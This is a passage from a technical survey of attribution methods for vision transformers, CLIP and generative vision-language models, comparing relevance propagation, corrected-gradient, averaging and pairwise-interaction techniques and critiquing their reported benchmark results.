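The softmax rule can also assign different relevances when the prediction stays the same. Adding 10 to both scores does not affect the attention weights, and therefore the prediction, but it changes the relevances from −0.10 and 0 to −0.55 and 0.45.

The equal split at products has a better justification, which Achtibat and colleagues connect to Shapley values. If two numbers start at zero and are set to their actual values one at a time, their product stays at zero until the second is set. The second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each number half. This is only an analogy for attention, because the weights in a row sum to 1 and can't all be set to zero.

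For layer normalization, passing relevance straight through gives 0.6 and 0 in the example with (3, 4), the same as holding the length constant.

At the bottom of the network, some relevance goes to the position vectors that the model adds to its patches, and a map over pixels has no natural place to show this share. *Revisiting LRP* criticizes existing methods for transformers for overlooking it, because doing so breaks conservation and discards information about the role of position.

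The procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It also assigns relevance to every neuron in the model, which makes some of its results easy to test. For example, Achtibat and colleagues took a language model that had answered "Arctic", switched off a neuron the method had identified, and activated others. The answer changed to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

### Treating attention weights as constants

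Ali and colleagues had proposed a simpler solution two years earlier. They treat the attention weights and the denominator in layer normalization as constants when computing the explanation. An attention head then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies. In the example above, P1 gets 0.9 and P2 gets 0.2, which add up to the full 1.1.

The method takes very little code. A programmer marks those two quantities as constants, so no gradient flows through them, and then computes gradient times input as usual.

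The drawback is that queries and keys receive no relevance. Suppose a collar in one patch makes the class token attend to a dog's face in another. The face receives relevance for what it contributed through its value vector, but the collar receives none for its effect on attention. AttnLRP is designed to include this effect, but its scores don't add up to the prediction.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments of attention in an ablation on 200 images. The Taylor rule for softmax preserved 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were treated as constants. On ViT-B, however, the Taylor rule located objects better, with a conservation error more than twice as large.

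Ali and colleagues tested each part of their method separately by adding words to an empty text in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On short film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.847 for gradient times input. Holding only the attention weights fixed raised it to 0.855, holding only layer normalization fixed raised it to 0.907, and holding both fixed raised it to 0.908. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from holding layer normalization fixed. TransMM scored 0.821 and rollout scored 0.713.

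Most of their datasets contain text. The only images were handwritten digits, which the model received as graphs of small regions, and there the gain was minimal, from 0.942 to 0.948. TransMM scored 0.426 on the digits, and rollout, at 0.358, barely beat a random order at 0.324. Gradient times input did well on the digits even though its sums were almost anticorrelated with the output of this same model, so a map can rank regions well even when its total is meaningless.

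Early implementations also had no rule for the activation functions in the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

### LibraGrad: correcting the gradient itself

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) generalize the diagnosis. They call a function complete if gradient times input, summed over the inputs and the biases, equals the output. Linear layers and ReLUs are complete, and so is any chain or sum of complete functions. Classical convolutional networks are therefore complete, which may explain why gradient methods worked well on them.

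Gradient-times-input scores no longer add up to the output when two complete functions are multiplied or divided. The product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) is 6, but the scores add up to 6 + 6 = 12. The quotient x₁/x₂ at (6, 2) is 3, but the scores add up to 3 − 3 = 0. A transformer does both operations, so some contributions are counted twice in its scores and others are lost.

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same. When both factors of a product are complete, it halves the gradient through each. When one factor is a complicated nonlinear function, it treats that factor as constant. It does this for the attention weights, the denominator in layer normalization, and the smooth gate inside activation functions like GELU. Ali and colleagues made the same choice for attention and normalization. LibraGrad adds a treatment of the remaining operations, and its corrected gradients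 can be used in any gradient-based method, including Grad-CAM variants and TransMM.

One of these methods is FullGrad, which adds the biases' contributions to gradient times input. Mehri and colleagues measured the average gap between the logit and the sum of the scores on 100 ImageNet images. Across seven models, the gap was 11.0 for ordinary FullGrad and 0.0 after the correction. Integrated Gradients, which should be complete in theory, had a gap of 6.2 with 50 steps. The gap was 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for Ali and colleagues' method. The last average is high mostly because the gap reached 1,233 on one model.

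The main test removes the regions with the highest attribution scores first and tracks how much accuracy falls, so a higher test score is better. The table gives averages over the seven models, except for TransMM, which doesn't run on one of them. FullGrad+ is a version of FullGrad that also adds up gradient times input at every layer.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
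| TransMM | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| Random order | 25.4 | |

The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, a model without attention, which supports the view that attention isn't the main cause. In the preprint of the same paper (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024), the average precision of FullGrad+ for localization, measured against object outlines, rose from 43.4 to 67.9.

Mehri and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to the improvement they describe as universal. On the largest DeiT-III model, the correction lowered one Grad-CAM variant's score in the localization test from 60.3 to 46.7. On X-rays, it lowered the removal score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

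An ablation on one model, EVA2-S, shows which corrections matter. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 in the removal test with all of them and 48.0 with none. Leaving out the correction for activation functions lowered the score by only 0.1 points, and ignoring the biases lowered it by 0.2. Without the correction for layer normalization, the score fell to 49.9, but without the corrections for both normalization and attention, it fell only to 61.2. Correcting attention without correcting normalization was therefore worse than correcting neither.

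The paper's strongest test uses FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed without leaving blank squares. One of its checks deletes the parts that a map marks as important, which should change the predicted class. On ViT-B, the correction raised FullGrad+'s score on this check from 56.8 to 90.2, and its score for distinguishing the evidence for different classes from 84.3 to 97.1.

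### DAVE: averaging over small shifts

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea in another form. It writes each layer as an input-dependent operation applied to the input, plus a bias: F(X) = L(X)X + B. The derivative then consists of L(X), which the paper calls the effective transformation, and the operator variation, which describes how L changes when the input changes slightly.

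In the example with (3, 4), the effective transformation multiplies x₁ by 1/5 and x₂ by 0, giving scores of 0.6 and 0. The operator variation contributes −0.216 and −0.384. Adding the two parts gives back 0.384 and −0.384. DAVE discards the operator variation, which Wróbel and colleagues consider responsible for much of the noise in gradient maps.

So far, the result is close to what LibraGrad computes, but the maps still contain grid patterns. These patterns come from cutting the image into patches and stay in place when the object moves. To reduce them, DAVE makes 50 copies of the image with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height, random mirroring and some noise. It computes the effective transformation for each copy, undoes the rotation, shift and mirroring, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the original image. Averaging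 preserves evidence that moves with the object and weakens the grid patterns.

For the main localization test, Wróbel and colleagues built 500 mosaics, each made of four ImageNet pictures from different classes. They measured what share of the positive attribution for each class fell on the picture of that class. A uniform map would score 25%.

| Model | DAVE | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
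| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% |
| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| DINO-B | 51.3% | 50.0% |

In a second test, of the share of positive attribution inside the object's box, DAVE came first on three of the four models. The exception was ViT-B, where it scored 78.6%, compared with 80.8% for Chefer and colleagues' method. DAVE also kept the model's confidence highest when the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first.

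The localization tables include neither the effective transformation without averaging nor AttnLRP with the same averaging, so DAVE's gains could come mostly from averaging over the 50 copies. Processing those copies also takes roughly 50 times as much compute as a single backward pass.

Averaging also means that the scores no longer have to add up to the logit, because the final map combines the original image with operations that the model applied to altered copies. The map describes how the model treats a neighborhood of similar pictures, so it can hide an unusual reaction to this exact picture. Mirroring isn't a small change, which matters if the class depends on left and right or the picture contains text.

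### HiLRP: four rules for many kinds of attention

These rules all assume a vision transformer in which every token can attend to every other. Many newer models change attention to save computation. Swin restricts it to small windows, and PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with plain products divided by a sum.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that these designs combine the same four types of operation in different ways:

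- Linear maps, where the basic rule applies.
- Products of two quantities that both depend on the image. HiLRP treats one factor as constant, as Ali and colleagues did with attention weights.
- Normalizations and gates, where HiLRP holds the denominator or the gate constant.
- Rearrangements, such as dividing tokens into windows, where each entry keeps its relevance and only changes place.

Swin's patch merging, for example, is a rearrangement that joins the vectors of four neighboring patches into one long vector, followed by a linear map that multiplies this vector by a matrix. If each step conserves relevance, so does any chain of steps, and a new model needs no new derivation as long as its parts fit the list. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) seeks generality differently, by propagating relevance through the graph of operations that the software already records to compute gradients.

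For linear maps, HiLRP uses a variant of the basic rule that favors positive evidence. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, with γ = 0.25, before computing the shares. If two inputs add 3 and −2 to an output of 1 through positive activations, the basic rule gives them relevances of 3 and −2, while the variant gives them 2.14 and −1.14. Both pairs sum to 1, but the variant produces a less noisy map.

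Nishankar and colleagues tested what happens without the new rules by applying AttnLRP to five of these models, with ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The table shows the sum of the scores as a fraction of the logit (ideally 1) and the share of images in which the map's highest point was on the object.

| Model | AttnLRP, sum | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
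| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

As in the (3, 4) example, the zeros appear because a normalization without a rule makes the positive and negative scores cancel. The maps still look good because even a map whose scores sum to zero has a highest point. HiLRP's software therefore stops with an error if any normalization runs without its rule.

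HiLRP's own sums are far from 1. Nishankar and colleagues report that conservation between tokens is exact to rounding error for the operations their proofs cover, and attribute the losses to the first layers, where the model turns pixels into tokens. On EfficientViT-B1, these losses leave 87% of the logit unaccounted for in the heatmap. The results also depend on γ, whose value the theory does not determine. On EfficientViT-B2, the total inflates sharply when γ is close to zero, and on every model γ affects where the map is brightest.

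MobileViT-v2 doesn't fit the four types because one of its normalizations averages over the whole image. HiLRP located objects less well on this model, scoring 0.86. HiLRP was also weak on the ordinary ViT-B, where its highest-scoring point was on the object in 70% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM.

The method can explain any number that a model computes, not just a logit. For a model trained without labels, Nishankar and colleagues explained the similarity between its outputs for an image and the mirrored image. Calculating this similarity involves dividing by the lengths of two vectors, so they had to hold those lengths constant, or the scores would have summed to zero.

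### Adding up does not make a map right

Giving each of the 196 patches an equal share of the logit conserves it exactly but reveals nothing about the image. It is also easy to make any map with a nonzero sum add up to the logit by multiplying it by a constant. This leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged, and a removal test uses only the ranking.

Conservation at every layer is a stricter requirement, but it still allows many different maps. HiLRP's γ is one example. The equal split at products is another, because its result depends on the order of multiplication. For the product of three numbers, (ab)c gives half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b, while a(bc) gives half to a and a quarter each to b and c. This matters in practice for linear attention. Without the division, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are the same function, and programmers prefer the second because it is faster.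 The equal split would give the values half of the relevance in the first form and a quarter in the second.

Achtibat and colleagues accept that conservation only narrows down the possible splits. They add that a faithful split should approximate the original function as closely as possible, so they start from Taylor expansions. Using a Taylor expansion helps less than it seems to, because the result depends on the reference point. Nishankar and colleagues cite research showing that every LRP rule contains such a hidden baseline, and that changing it changes which evidence gets credit.

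Mehri and colleagues call completeness a necessary condition for a faithful explanation, but their results suggest that a method can do well in removal tests without it. On ImageNet with ViT-B, gradient times input with LibraGrad, which is complete except for the biases, scored 38.6. Raw attention, whose scores don't add up to the logit, scored 44.6, and TransMM with ordinary gradients scored 58.2. FullGrad+ with LibraGrad scored 63.1, close to the best result of 63.9, but its total isn't the logit either, because it adds up the scores from every layer. The corrected gradients clearly help, but these numbers don't show that completeness is the reason.

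A more direct reply is to compare the maps with Shapley values, which don't depend on how a programmer arranges the computation. Relevance scores and Shapley values can differ a lot even in the small example. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for f at (3, 4) are 0.8 for x₁ and −0.2 for x₂, while holding the length constant gives scores of 0.6 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.6, but only the Shapley values reflect the fact that setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

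Exact Shapley values take too much computation for an image, so Nishankar and colleagues estimated them for image segments, using 50 images and 64 random orders. They then computed the rank correlation between these estimates and each method's map, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
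| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

HiLRP is the only method that does reasonably well on all three models. This is evidence for HiLRP, but weaker evidence for the value of conservation. Grad-CAM, whose scores don't sum to any particular value, matches HiLRP on Swin, and the difference between them on PVT is within the noise. Integrated Gradients, which satisfies completeness by definition, does much worse than both. A correlation of about 0.5 also leaves a lot of disagreement about which segments matter.

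Conservation is more convincing as a check for errors. If the scores for a confident prediction sum to zero, something went wrong in the backward pass, and you could not tell this from the heatmap's appearance or the position of its highest point. Reading a patch's score as a share of the logit requires more than passing this check. When the sums range from 13% to 77% of the logit, the same score means different things on different models.

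## CLIP: which image regions produce a match with a text

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores how well an image matches any text a user types in. For CLIP, attribution methods explain this score instead of a class logit.

CLIP has two separate encoders. The image encoder, here usually a vision transformer, produces a single vector F_I by multiplying the class token from the last layer by a learned matrix P. The text encoder, also a transformer, produces a vector F_T of the same length from the token at the end of the text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

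S = F_I · F_T / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖).

CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web. Training raised each image's similarity to its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a sentence like "An image of a Chihuahua" for every candidate class and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the photograph.

The text therefore acts as the class. In an ordinary vision transformer, the logit for "dog" is the dot product of the class token and a learned weight vector for "dog". In CLIP, the text encoder produces that vector, so the gradient of S changes with the text just as the gradient of a logit changes with the class. Relevance propagation can also be applied to S, and Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP explains it without additional rules. The cross-attention rules and the per-word Grad-CAM maps for BLIP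 don't apply, because CLIP has no attention between its two encoders.

### Maps that favor the background

The quickest way to make a heatmap for CLIP uses no gradients. This method multiplies each patch token from the last layer by P, as CLIP does with the class token, and computes the cosine similarity between the result and the text vector. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these maps are often inverted, with the background brighter than the named object.

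They measured this as the average score on the object minus the average score elsewhere, on maps rescaled to 0–100%. The difference was negative for all five CLIP image encoders on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9 points. Many maps also had bright spots unrelated to the text.

Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to the attention step. Queries, keys and values come from three different matrices, and CLIP's training on whole images did not make patches with the same content attend to each other. A patch on a dog may therefore get most of its new content from patches on the lawn. Their method, CLIP Surgery, replaces QKᵀ with VVᵀ, so that each patch attends to patches with similar value vectors.

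Making this change in several layers at once disrupts the model, because later layers receive unfamiliar tokens. CLIP Surgery therefore keeps the original computation unchanged and adds a parallel path that sums the modified attention outputs from layer 7 onward and skips the MLPs.

The bright spots appeared even when the text was empty, so Li and colleagues treat them as features that all texts share. For each patch, they subtract a weighted average of its similarities to all the candidate texts. A wall patch with a similarity of 0.2 to every text then gets about zero. The map for "dog" therefore depends on the other candidate texts, although the similarity score for "dog" doesn't.

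On the PASCAL Context dataset with ViT-B/16, the new attention path raised the difference between object and background from −16.7 to 31.2 points, and the subtraction raised it to 34.3. Overlap with the object's outline rose from 15.8% to 46.3%.

The maps can't show that CLIP prefers backgrounds, which is what Li and colleagues conclude from them. The score never uses the final patch tokens, which are untrained, so an inverted map may reflect only what happens to be in those tokens. The repaired map has a similar problem, because VVᵀ isn't the attention that produced the score. However, changing the attention in the last layer alone raised the difference to 29.1 points, so the value vectors entering that step, which the class token also draws on, still hold information about the objects at their positions.

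### Grad-ECLIP: channel weights and spatial weights

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, build their map from these value vectors. In the last layer, the attention output for the class token is o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention weight on patch *i* and vᵢ is its value vector. Because the skip connections add up the layers' outputs, Zhao and colleagues approximate the similarity as a sum with one term per layer. They then replace the last layer's term with a linear function of o that has the same gradient. The coefficients of this function are the channel weights:

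w = ∂S/∂o.

Inserting the sum for o gives each patch a share of aᵢ(w · vᵢ). This is the same product of attention and gradient that TransMM computes, restricted to one row of one layer. In CLIP, however, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches, and the resulting map looked just like raw attention. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace aᵢ with a looser spatial weight λᵢ, the match between query and key rescaled so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

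Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ · (w · vᵢ)).

With matching scores of 5, 4 and 1, the softmax weights would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while the spatial weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The spatial weighting brings the second patch's weight much closer to the first's, and the last patch contributes nothing, whatever its value vector contains.

They also compute the attention with a single large head, because maps from the usual 12 heads highlighted the surroundings as well as the object. Both changes produce cleaner maps, but the maps reflect less closely how CLIP computes the score. If CLIP recognized a surfboard partly by the waves, the 12-head map might be more accurate.

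Zhao and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with ViT-B/16, using the correct class name as the text. They deleted or inserted half of the pixels in 100 steps and averaged CLIP's accuracy over the steps. For the pointing game, they used about 12,400 images with outlined objects.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on object |
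|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 14% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| TransMM | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.254 | 0.372 | 84% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |

Most of the improvement remains without the spatial weights, so it comes mainly from the gradient and the value vectors. CLIP Surgery ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery's maps give almost the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions miss the most important pixels.

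In a user study, 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The round without heatmaps always came first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The same formula scores words when applied to the text encoder, where Zhao and colleagues add up the scores from the last eight layers. Grad-ECLIP also works on CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder, which ends in an attention layer, and on BLIP and ordinary vision transformer classifiers. It doesn't directly apply to ALBEF, the model from *Align before Fuse*, because ALBEF passes the encoders' outputs through more attention layers that mix image and text.

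### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention

Without spatial weights, Grad-ECLIP scores a patch by w · vᵢ, the gradient of the similarity with respect to the attention weight on that patch. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of gradient in every layer.

For layer *l*, they average all the tokens that leave the layer and compute a score s_l between this average and the text, as if the model ended there. They take the gradient of s_l with respect to the layer's attention maps, set negative entries to zero, and average over the heads and over all the rows. This leaves one number per patch, and the final map is the average over the L layers:

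E = (1/L) · Σ_l mean over heads and rows of (∂s_l/∂A_l)⁺.

In TransMM, a background patch with a very large attention weight can stay bright even if its gradient is small. LeGrad avoids this by leaving out the attention weight. However, its patch scores then measure how sensitive the similarity is to attention on a patch, rather than how much the patch contributed. A patch that received almost no attention can score highly if more attention to it would have raised the similarity. The scores s_l for the middle layers are also not outputs of the real model, which never compares those layers with a text.

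LeGrad nevertheless does well in removal tests. On ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, removing the highest-scoring regions first gave LeGrad an area under the accuracy curve of 15.1 (lower is better), compared with 18.7 for TransMM and 23.0 for rollout. On bigG/14, which has 2.5 billion parameters, the area was 21.3 for LeGrad and 29.2 for TransMM. LeGrad worked best with only a few layers on ViT-B/16 but needed more on the larger models.

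The gap in localization is far larger. On OpenImagesV7, a dataset with thousands of object names, LeGrad's overlap score was 48.4, against 8.7 for Grad-CAM and 5.9 for TransMM. Part of this gap probably comes from the cutoff at half of the map's range, as in the comparison with Attention Guided CAM.

Bousselham and colleagues also adapted LeGrad to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that has no class token. In SigLIP, a learned query attends to the final patch tokens and combines them into one vector. LeGrad applies this pooling step to every layer's tokens and uses the gradient with respect to the pooling weights. It again beat TransMM in the removal test, scoring 18.5 against 22.4 (lower is better).

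SigLIP needed one more correction, because every method highlighted the same background regions whatever the text was. Bousselham and colleagues made a map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and erased every location that scored above 0.8 in it from the other maps. Like the subtraction in CLIP Surgery, this is reasonable if the question is why the image matches "dog" better than other texts. But if the background raises the similarity to every text, it also contributes to the score for "dog", and the corrected map leaves out that contribution.

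### The image vector as a sum

The gradient methods start from the score and work backward. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, work forward, using the fact that skip connections only ever add. The class token after the last layer is its starting vector plus the output of every attention step and every MLP. Multiplying each term by P gives

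F_I = P·z₀ + Σ_l P·attention_l + Σ_l P·MLP_l,

where z₀ is the starting vector and each output is the one at the class token. The normalization before P isn't linear, but they handle it by rescaling every term with the mean and variance measured for that image.

An attention output is a sum over heads and tokens, so the second part splits into terms c(i, l, h), one for each token *i*, layer *l* and head *h*. ViT-B/16 has 197 × 12 × 12 = 28,368 of them. Each term is a vector in the space that images and texts share, and its dot product with F_T is how much it adds to the match before dividing by the vectors' lengths.

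To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their average over ImageNet's validation images and measured CLIP's classification accuracy. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy only from 70.2% to 67.0% on ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% on ViT-L/14. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well lowered accuracy steeply.

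They then labeled the heads in these four layers with text, using an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. It finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many images, removes that direction from the output and from the other descriptions, and repeats. In ViT-L/14, the top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads got descriptions of colors, places, textures or numbers of objects. The model still reached 72.8% accuracy when they kept only the part of each head's output that lay along 60 descriptions and replaced everything else with averages.

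Gandelsman and colleagues tested these labels by intervention, which matters because such labels are easy to overinterpret. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land. Replacing the terms of the heads labeled with locations raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Replacing the terms of ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five tries. The gain was much smaller on ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%, and many heads had no clear role.

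Summing the terms by patch instead of by head gives a heatmap for any text. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract from it the average map over all ImageNet classes, much as CLIP Surgery does. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, the overlap between their heatmaps and the objects was 54.5%, compared with 47.5% for a method by Chefer and colleagues.

LeGrad's comparison lists only 40.3% for the patch sum on what appears to be the same benchmark, with identical numbers for the older methods. LeGrad's own 58.7% is therefore either 4 or 18 points ahead, depending on which patch-sum figure is used. In localization on OpenImagesV7, the patch sum scored 9.4 and LeGrad 48.4. But the two methods tied at 15.1 when Bousselham and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring regions first, so a method can evidently localize much better without doing better on this test.

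### Effects that pass through later layers

The sum includes only what each component adds directly to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out indirect effects, in which one layer changes a later layer's output.

Suppose layer 3 copies evidence of a dog from patch P1 into the token of patch P2, and a head in layer 11 passes it on to the class token, where it adds 0.1 to the match. The sum attributes the full 0.1 to layer 11 and to patch P2. Replacing layer 3's term with its average leaves the match unchanged, because layer 3 wrote nothing useful to the class token. But disabling layer 3 itself, or hiding P1, would remove the 0.1.

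Replacing all of the MLPs' direct terms, for example, lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by about three points. But when Jiang and colleagues switched off the few MLP neurons that cause the bright background spots in a model of the same size, accuracy fell by about 20%. Those neurons change patch tokens that later layers use, so this influence isn't counted in the neurons' own terms in the sum.

The patch map therefore shows where the late layers picked up information, which may have originated elsewhere in the image. Grad-ECLIP's one-layer map has the same limitation.

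### A caption with two objects

All of these maps give each patch a single score for the whole text. This hides something when the text names more than one thing. Take a photograph of a dog and a car with the caption "a dog next to a car". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the image vector be the sum of a dog patch and a car patch, and the text vector the sum of the words "dog" and "car". The similarity is then a sum of four products, one for each pair of a patch and a word:

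| | "dog" | "car" | Total for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.12 | −0.02 | **0.10** |
| Car patch | −0.02 | 0.12 | **0.10** |
| Total for the word | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.20** |

A heatmap shows the right-hand column, in which both patches score 0.10. If a model wrongly matched the dog patch with "car" and the car patch with "dog", the 0.12s and −0.02s would swap. Every total would stay the same, so neither a heatmap over patches nor scores for words could distinguish this model from one that matched them correctly.

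*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in general. A dot product multiplies image features by text features, so what a patch adds to the score always depends on the text. In the table, the dog patch adds 0.12 if the caption contains only "dog" and subtracts 0.02 if it contains only "car".

One way around this is to make separate maps for the texts "dog" and "car". Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this often works. On 60 images, they compared Grad-ECLIP's map for a two-word phrase with the sum of its maps for the two words, and the cosine similarity was about 0.98 when the phrase fit the image. But each word is a different text with its own score, so the separate maps don't divide up the score of the full caption, in which the text encoder has mixed the words.

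### Scores for pairs of patches and words

Moeller and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. They choose a baseline for each input, a black image a′ and a text b′ made of padding tokens, and start from the difference

S(a, b) − S(a′, b) − S(a, b′) + S(a′, b′),

which keeps only what the image and the text produce together. This difference equals a double integral of the second derivative of S with respect to both inputs. Since the encoders are separate, the double integral splits into two ordinary ones. Each averages the derivatives of one encoder's output along the path from baseline to input, usually over 50 steps. Multiplying the two results gives the score of image feature *i* and text feature *j*:

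A_ij = (a − a′)ᵢ · Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ · (b − b′)ⱼ,

where Jᵃ and Jᵇ are the averaged derivatives and *k* runs over the entries of the shared vector. Adding up the features of each patch and each word gives a table like the one above. Its total equals the difference, apart from numerical error, and equals the similarity itself only if the three terms with a baseline are close to zero.

They tested the method on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with captions and boxes around the objects. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the highest-scoring patch for an object's name was inside that object's box in 79% of cases, compared with 55% for the next best pair method. For captions that name two objects in the image, the score between a word and its own object was positive 97.1% of the time, and the score between a word and the other object was negative 65.6% of the time. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score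 for the pair, as in the table.

Positive scores for the wrong object were common in scenes with objects that usually appear together, such as kitchens and tennis courts. This could mean that CLIP confuses the objects or uses one as evidence for the other. The method usually computes its scores at the next-to-last hidden layer, where the tokens have already exchanged information. A patch token's score may therefore also reflect content from elsewhere in the image.

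Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words and records the similarity each time. It then fits a formula that predicts the similarity from the set M of tokens left visible:

S(M) ≈ e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ,

with one number for every visible token and one for every visible pair. The pairs can also be two patches or two words. The fit minimizes the squared error over sets in which each token stays visible with probability *p*, which makes the results weighted Banzhaf interactions, a relative of Shapley values from game theory. A higher *p* keeps the test images closer to real photographs.

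This takes many similarity scores, but CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions yield a million scores from only 2,000 encodings. The number of token pairs is harder to manage. A ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs, so the default for large inputs is to keep the 72 tokens with the highest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

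Baniecki and colleagues compared methods on images assembled from four ImageNet pictures, with texts that named one to four of the objects. They scored each method by the share of the total weight with the right sign, which is positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. A random map scores 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
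| TransMM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values for single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP (*p* = 0.7) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first three methods could not have succeeded with four objects. They give each patch a single score, so every word gets the same map, and if that map is positive everywhere, on average only a quarter of its weight can be in the right place. The table therefore confirms the argument about interactions but is weak evidence of how well those methods explain a single object. The test is also valid only if CLIP itself connects each word with the right picture.

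In removal tests that hid both patches and words, FIxLIP did best, while Moeller and colleagues' method ranked the tokens poorly. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the method scores only pairs of a patch and a word, leaving out single tokens and pairs within the image or the caption. In Moeller and colleagues' tests, which changed one input and left the other intact, their method usually outperformed the other pair methods.

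Pair scores can reveal mistaken matches that would look sensible in a heatmap. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the caption describes a doll hanging between two parking meters, and the strongest interaction is between the word "doll" and a patch with the printed word "dollar". But judging a match with "a black dog next to a white car" requires knowing whether the same patch supports both "black" and "dog". This involves three tokens at once, and neither method scores triples.

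## Models that write answers: which image tokens produce a word

CLIP scores existing text, while a generative vision-language model writes its own text in response to an image and a question. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution method therefore has to explain many outputs, each of which depends on the question and the earlier words of the answer as well as the image.

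### One token at a time

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, has three parts. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of patch tokens. A two-layer network converts these 576 vectors into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The language model, itself a transformer, receives these image tokens first and the question after them. It predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer y₁ … yₙ is a product with one factor per token:

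P(answer) = Πₜ P(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Each factor comes from its own set of logits, so each token has its own attribution map.

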